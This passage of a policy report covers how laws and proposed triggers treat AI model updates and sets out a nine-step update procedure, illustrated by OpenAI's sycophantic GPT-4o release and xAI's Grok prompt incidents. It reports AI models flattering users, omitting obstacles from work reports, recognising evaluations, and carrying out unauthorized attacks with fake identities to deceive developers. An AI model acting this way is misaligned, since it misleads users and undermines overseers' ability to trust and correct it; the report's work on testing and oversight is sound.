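The developer must notify the businesses that use its system within a "reasonable time", which may be after the update. It does not have to compare versions or obtain approval. Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each business about them directly. The developer must also keep records, including version identifiers and changelogs, for three years.

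Applicants do not receive these notices. When the system contributed to a refusal, the applicant can ask for its name and version number, provided it has a version number and the developer has supplied it. An advice charity that collected these answers could find that refusals rose after a particular version appeared. However, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation first.

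The duty to send notice has two important gaps. A lender that builds a model only for its own use does not count as a developer, so no one has to send a notice when the model changes. The supplier of a general-purpose model is also usually exempt if it does not market the model for such decisions and its terms prohibit that use. Such a supplier could point an alias at a new snapshot, and this law would not require it to tell a hiring-tool vendor that relies on that alias.

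### Triggers based on behavior and components

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms like "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation, and possibly a new classification under the EU AI Act |
| Behavioral drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
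| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

They also propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, because companies' terms often restrict benchmarking. The protection might require researchers to explain their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial aim.

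The component trigger would cover the prompt and filter changes that a compute threshold misses, and a company could apply it without measuring anything. But the listed components do not include the model's weights, so a small fine-tune below the other two thresholds would require no disclosure, even if it changed how the model treated one group of applicants. Adding weights to the list would close this gap.

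Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviors should count and how to set the drift threshold. They acknowledge that companies may tune their models to the fixed prompts while behavior changes on other prompts, and suggest rotating the tests or giving private ones to qualified outsiders. A company could also stay below the thresholds by splitting a large change into small updates, unless the tests compare each version with a fixed baseline. Splitting would not avoid the component trigger, which has no minimum size. But outsiders usually cannot see a system prompt, so enforcing that trigger would depend on inspections or whistleblowers.

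False alarms are a bigger problem for the drift trigger. For example, the extra tables in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers might have set off a general drift test even if no decision had changed. The same test could miss a serious shift. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 prompts are loan applications. If an update reverses every loan decision, only 1% of all answers change, which is below a 2% threshold. Separate thresholds for each type of case would detect this, but they would cause more false alarms or require larger case sets.

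The burden also depends on the trigger. A company that changes a prompt, filter or router three times a working day would record about 750 changes a year. Software could write most of these entries, and an auditor could search them after a suspicious shift, but few customers would read them. A direct notice when drift crosses a threshold would serve customers better. If an exact description of a filter change would help people get around the filter, the public entry could give only the date and the component.

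The capability trigger is more expensive because each update must be tested to find out whether it has crossed the threshold. A company would need to run a short test on every update and a full evaluation on the few that fail it. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist because of the costs and the greater exposure to audits. Their proposal is meant for hosted services, and they have not worked out how to apply it to models that anyone can download and modify.

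### Four updates under each law

Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool built on another company's frontier model. The table shows how each law and the proposal would classify four updates. The California and New York column assumes the model's developer makes the change to its own service, because those laws do not cover the vendor.

| Update | EU high-risk rules | EU compute threshold | California and New York | Colorado | Three triggers |
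|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Below | Depends on the developer's criteria | Notice if likely to affect rankings materially | Disclose |
| Retrained refusal filter | Same test | Below | Depends on the developer's criteria | Notice if likely to affect results materially | Disclose, and re-evaluate if refusals change significantly |
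| Small fine-tune | Same test | Below | Depends on the developer's criteria | Notice if likely to affect rankings materially | Nothing unless drift or capability crosses a threshold |
| New base model | Same test, but more likely to qualify | Does not apply, since the new model's developer is already its provider | Report | Notice very likely | Re-evaluation very likely |

The laws are clearest about a new base model, although that update may barely affect applicants. If the vendor tests the model carefully and adjusts the prompt, the tool could rank nearly everyone as before. But a one-line prompt telling the old model to mark down career breaks could remove many parents from the shortlist. Colorado's law would probably require a notice to employers about that change. Under the EU rules, the vendor would need a new assessment if the resulting bias affected the tool's compliance, but someone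 would have to measure the bias first.

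## An update procedure for developers and regulators

The vendor of a hiring tool cannot tell whether an update needs a new assessment, or whether employers must be notified, until someone has measured what the update changed. The vendor can also use these measurements to decide whether to release the update. The procedure in this section has nine steps, from proposal to rollback. It takes its pass marks from medical device plans and its notices from public law, and no single law requires all of it. A failed update at OpenAI, which the company described in unusual detail, illustrates most of the steps.

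### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was too sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new uses of customer feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main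 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.90 for quality and 0.50 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.70 and 0.95. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.75. Three changes then each add five percentage points to that weight. With any one or two of them, the honest answer still wins, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would approve them all. With all three, the honest answer loses by 0.76 to 0.79, and training starts to favor flattery.

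OpenAI tested the combined update, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

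The A/B test was poor evidence on this point because it measured whether people liked the answers. The new reward signal had trained the model to achieve something close to that, so a flattering model would probably do well.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company edited the system prompt to limit the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a first public account that attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

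OpenAI then promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to state their known limitations.

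### Who signs each step

The table shows one way to divide the work. The policy owner is whoever has authority over the stated rule, such as the head of a city's care department.

| Step | Who signs | What a regulator should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify the update | Release manager | Every component that changed, with old and new versions |
| 2. State the intended rule changes | Policy owner | The statement, dated before testing |
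| 3. Fix the acceptance criteria | Policy owner and head of testing | The criteria, the baseline version and any later edits |
| 4. Test | Head of testing | All results, including failed attempts and the minimum detectable change |
| 5. Review unexpected shifts | Someone outside the team | The cases reviewed, testers' concerns and the reviewer's reasons |
| 6. Publish a notice | Policy owner | The notice and the results behind each figure |
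| 7. Release in stages | Release manager | The size of each stage and the conditions for moving on |
| 8. Monitor | Head of operations | Decisions, overrides and complaints, sorted by version |
| 9. Reverse if needed | Any senior person on duty | The date of the last rollback drill and how long it took |

A small organization can combine most of these roles, but whoever reviews unexpected shifts should not have helped build the update. One person should be able to approve reversing it, because waiting for a committee prolongs the harm.

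### Classifying the update

It is safer to classify an update by what the system decides than by the size of the change. A one-word edit to the prompt of a system that affects people's benefits would then get the full procedure, while a new model that suggests recipes may not need it. Classifying by size, with a quick check for a small edit and full testing for a new model, is simplest, but it would have failed in April 2025, when OpenAI expected a subtle change. An update that seems routine should still be tested on the fixed case set, and get the full procedure if more decisions change than noise can explain.

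The classification has to cover everything that reaches the model, as xAI found twice in 2025. xAI said the unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt in May had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the language model, and said the model itself had not changed. The update had reintroduced old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The instructions were active for about 16 hours.

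Publishing prompts was an improvement because it lets outsiders compare successive versions. But it doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use, and a program can add other instructions to it. A developer should therefore log the complete text the model receives and have its software reject any edit that a second person has not approved. A regulator can then ask for the text behind a particular answer and compare it with the published prompt.

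### Stating the intended change

Before testing, the policy owner writes down which decisions should change, in which direction and by roughly how much, and which should stay the same. For the home-care system, the statement might read: "A fall in the past year should count more toward approval. Approval rates for people who have not fallen should stay within 3 points of the current version's." For a compressed model intended only to save money, the owner would write just that no group's decisions should change by more than a set limit.

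A published specification can't replace this statement. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are stated rules. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update. In training, OpenAI considers whether answers follow the Model Spec and whether they are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The document's influence therefore depends on how much weight training gives it, and an update can change that weight without changing the document.

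Specifications are still useful. Because the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, nobody had to argue about whether the April behavior was a fault or a deliberate choice. Specifications also give testers a standard to measure behavior against. A regulator who receives one as evidence should ask how often the exact snapshot in use followed it, and in which cases.

### Setting pass marks and testing

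Some acceptance criteria should be absolute limits, while others can be traded off against each other. Abbas and colleagues recommend checking the limits first. For harms that cannot defensibly be traded against benefits, such as severe clinical errors, the developer caps the probability and rejects any system that exceeds the cap, whatever its other gains. The developer then compares the remaining systems on usefulness and cost. Caps suit severe, recognizable harms. Applying them to every measure of ordinary error would block nearly any update, since most updates make something slightly worse.

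The April update suggests two further rules. Developers should test the combination they plan to release, even if each part has passed separately. Their tests should also include at least one measure that the training did not reward. For example, if training used customers' approval, experts could judge whether the advice was sound.

A repair made after a failed test is another update. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that it found the two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Such an adjustment can also make a model refuse legitimate requests, so the developer should rerun the complete test, not just the part that failed.

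Customers of a hosted model need their own pass marks, because a provider cannot test for every customer's requirements. Chishti and colleagues suggest that if a new model falls short, the customer adapt the prompt, change how it uses the model, or switch to a fallback, and then test again. These changes take time, so they work best when the customer can keep using the old snapshot in the meantime.

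### Reviewing unexpected shifts

The reviewer looks at changes that the policy owner's statement did not predict. A warning like "slightly off" is hard to act on, but a reviewer could have turned it into a test within days. For example, staff could write 200 prompts about bad plans, such as quitting a job to sell a hopeless invention, each in two versions, one where the user sounds proud of the plan and one where the user sounds neutral. If pride increased the new model's endorsements more than the old model's, the testers' suspicion was justified. The reviewer also needs the power to delay the release while staff run the test.

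The choice of reviewer depends on the stakes. A colleague from another team costs little and knows the system, but has the same employer and deadlines as the team making the update. An outside auditor costs more, takes longer and needs secure access, which is easier to justify for systems that decide on benefits or liberty, or that could cause serious harm.

Outside testers can also find problems that a company's own tests miss. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its Sol model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before release in simulated cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5,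 in some cases creating fake identities to deceive developers. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so its result describes what the model attempts, not what customers would experience. The two findings can both be true because the tasks were different, but anyone who saw only OpenAI's would have judged the model too favorably.

A company's own safety checks can stop a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to exceed its instructions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should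 not make this decision. This cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept the downsides of canceling a release, but it is little help in judging the models OpenAI did release. To judge those, outsiders need to see the criteria and the results.

### What a change notice should contain

OpenAI's November 2026 release shows how much developers now disclose. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Customers need to know this because a report that leaves out a missing file makes an unfinished job look complete.

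Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The same model therefore has different effective rules inside and outside Codex, and a company that builds its own agent should not assume that it will see the same reduction. The improvement in simulated work also calls for some caution because, as Mowshowitz notes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated.

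Published results can be wrong, so a notice needs its own dated record of corrections. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised the health results in its safety report for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log.

Release notes like these are written for customers, but people subject to a system's decisions need a shorter notice that also tells them how to object. Here is an example for an invented update to the home-care system.

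| Change notice | Home-care decisions |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.2 replaces 4.1 |
| Start date | 1 March 2027, for applications received from that day |
| Intended change | A fall in the past year now counts more toward approval. The city's care committee agreed to this on 12 January 2027. |
| Test | Both versions decided the same 4,000 applications, which we chose at random from last year's. |
| Result | 208 decisions (5.2%) changed. Two runs of the old version differed on 40 (1%). |
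| Known side effect | The system now approves fewer people who have not fallen and live with someone else. We did not intend this and do not yet know the cause. The drop is within our limit of 3 points. |
| What we may have missed | Changes of less than about 3 points for people who fell, or 1.5 points for the other groups below. We had too few applicants under 50 to check them separately. |
| To challenge a decision | Within 60 days, ask for a member of staff to decide your case without the system. We will also tell you what version 4.1 would have decided. |
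| To object to the rule | Write to the care committee by 30 April 2027. It will publish its reply. |

| Group | Applications | Refusal to approval | Approval to refusal | Change in approval rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell in the past year | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | +8.0 points (6.1 to 9.9) |
| No fall, lives alone | 1,200 | 18 | 18 | 0.0 points (−1.0 to 1.0) |
| No fall, lives with someone | 1,800 | 18 | 54 | −2.0 points (−2.9 to −1.1) |
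| Everyone | 4,000 | 126 | 82 | +1.1 points (0.4 to 1.8) |

A critic can see from the notice that 36 of the 1,200 decisions about people who live alone and have not fallen changed, even though the group's approval rate stayed the same. That is about three times as many changes as expected from the overall noise. The reviewer should have read those 36 files before signing, and a charity could reasonably ask what they contained.

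If an update makes a contested choice, the city should announce it some weeks before release, but it can announce a routine correction on the day of release.

### Releasing in stages and monitoring

A developer can release an update to everyone, to a small share of users, or in "shadow" mode, where the new version processes live cases but only the old version's decisions take effect. Starting with a small share of users suits a chatbot, because it limits harm and shows how people respond. A staged release is harder to defend for public benefits, since two similar applicants would face different rules on the same day purely by chance. Shadow mode avoids this problem but requires running both versions.

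The choice of first users affects what a developer can learn from a staged release. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners. Trusted partners are a sensible choice when the main fear is misuse, but they are unlikely to behave like the general public. If they reported no problems, that would be weak evidence that the model is free of a fault such as sycophancy, which may appear mainly when people ask for personal advice.

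Small stages also miss rare faults. A developer needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that affects one case in 1,000. ChatGPT would reach that number almost immediately, but a city with 1,000 applications a month would take three months. The city should therefore rely more on testing updates on old cases.

Monitoring can use automatic checks, complaints, or a random sample of cases that people read. Automatic checks are fast and cover every case, but they find only the problems they were designed to find. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which requires significant computing power. Complaints can reveal unexpected problems, but people rarely complain about a rule change they don't know about. Reading a random sample is slow, but it includes cases from people who don't complain.

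Before the first stage begins, the release manager should set the conditions for stopping the release. For the home-care update, one condition could be a fall of more than 3 points in any group's approval rate, measured in shadow mode. Otherwise, the people who have just released the update have to decide under pressure whether it has failed.

### Returning to an earlier version

To roll back an update, a developer must have kept the old snapshot along with its prompt, filters, tools and search documents, because the old model may not work properly with newer parts. OpenAI still had the previous GPT-4o available, but took about 24 hours to switch back without causing further problems. Developers should practice the switch before they need it.

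A rollback can also bring back an old fault, such as a security hole that the update had closed. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced, but the company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update, so the earlier version was not necessarily free of the problem. The developer should list what the update had fixed and decide whether a temporary filter or human review can handle those faults after a rollback. If the old fault is worse than the new one, the developer should keep the update and repair it.

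Switching back does not undo decisions already made. Suppose the city withdraws version 4.2 after a month and 1,000 applications. Based on the test figures, version 4.2 will have refused about 20 people whom version 4.1 would have approved, and approved about 30 whom version 4.1 would have refused. The city can rerun the refusals on version 4.1 and contact anyone whose result changes. It is usually better to let the extra approvals stand, because taking care away from people who have begun to rely on it could do more harm than paying for it.

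Pinned versions, which let a customer stay on one snapshot, have similar limits. They give the customer time to test, and they should be the default for a system that decides on benefits. But a pin usually fixes only the model. The provider's filters and serving software can still change or fail, as in Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure bugs. The customer also keeps the snapshot's known faults and must move when the provider retires it. Someone should review each pin at least once a year, so that the customer has time to test a replacement before then.

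### Urgent safety fixes

Sometimes a developer should release an update before publishing a notice about it. If people are using a prompt to extract private medical records, every day of consultation exposes more patients, and attackers could learn what to try from a detailed notice. OpenAI made an urgent fix of this kind when it edited its system prompt on the night of 27 April, and it published its first account of the problem two days later.

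Developers could come to label updates "urgent" as a normal way to avoid scrutiny. One safeguard is to have a named senior person declare the emergency, give the reason in writing and approve only the change needed to stop the harm. The team still runs a short set of critical tests, which takes hours at most. It publishes a notice within, say, three days, leaving out details that would help attackers. The fix expires after 30 days unless it has passed the full procedure.

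Emergency fixes should expire because they are often crude. A filter that blocks every question about medication may be right for a weekend, but if it stays for a year, patients lose useful answers under a rule that nobody properly considered. If removing the filter would bring back the danger, the policy owner can extend it, but should have to sign again and publish the reason. A regulator should ask what share of the year's updates the developer called urgent, and how many of those fixes are still in place without a full test.
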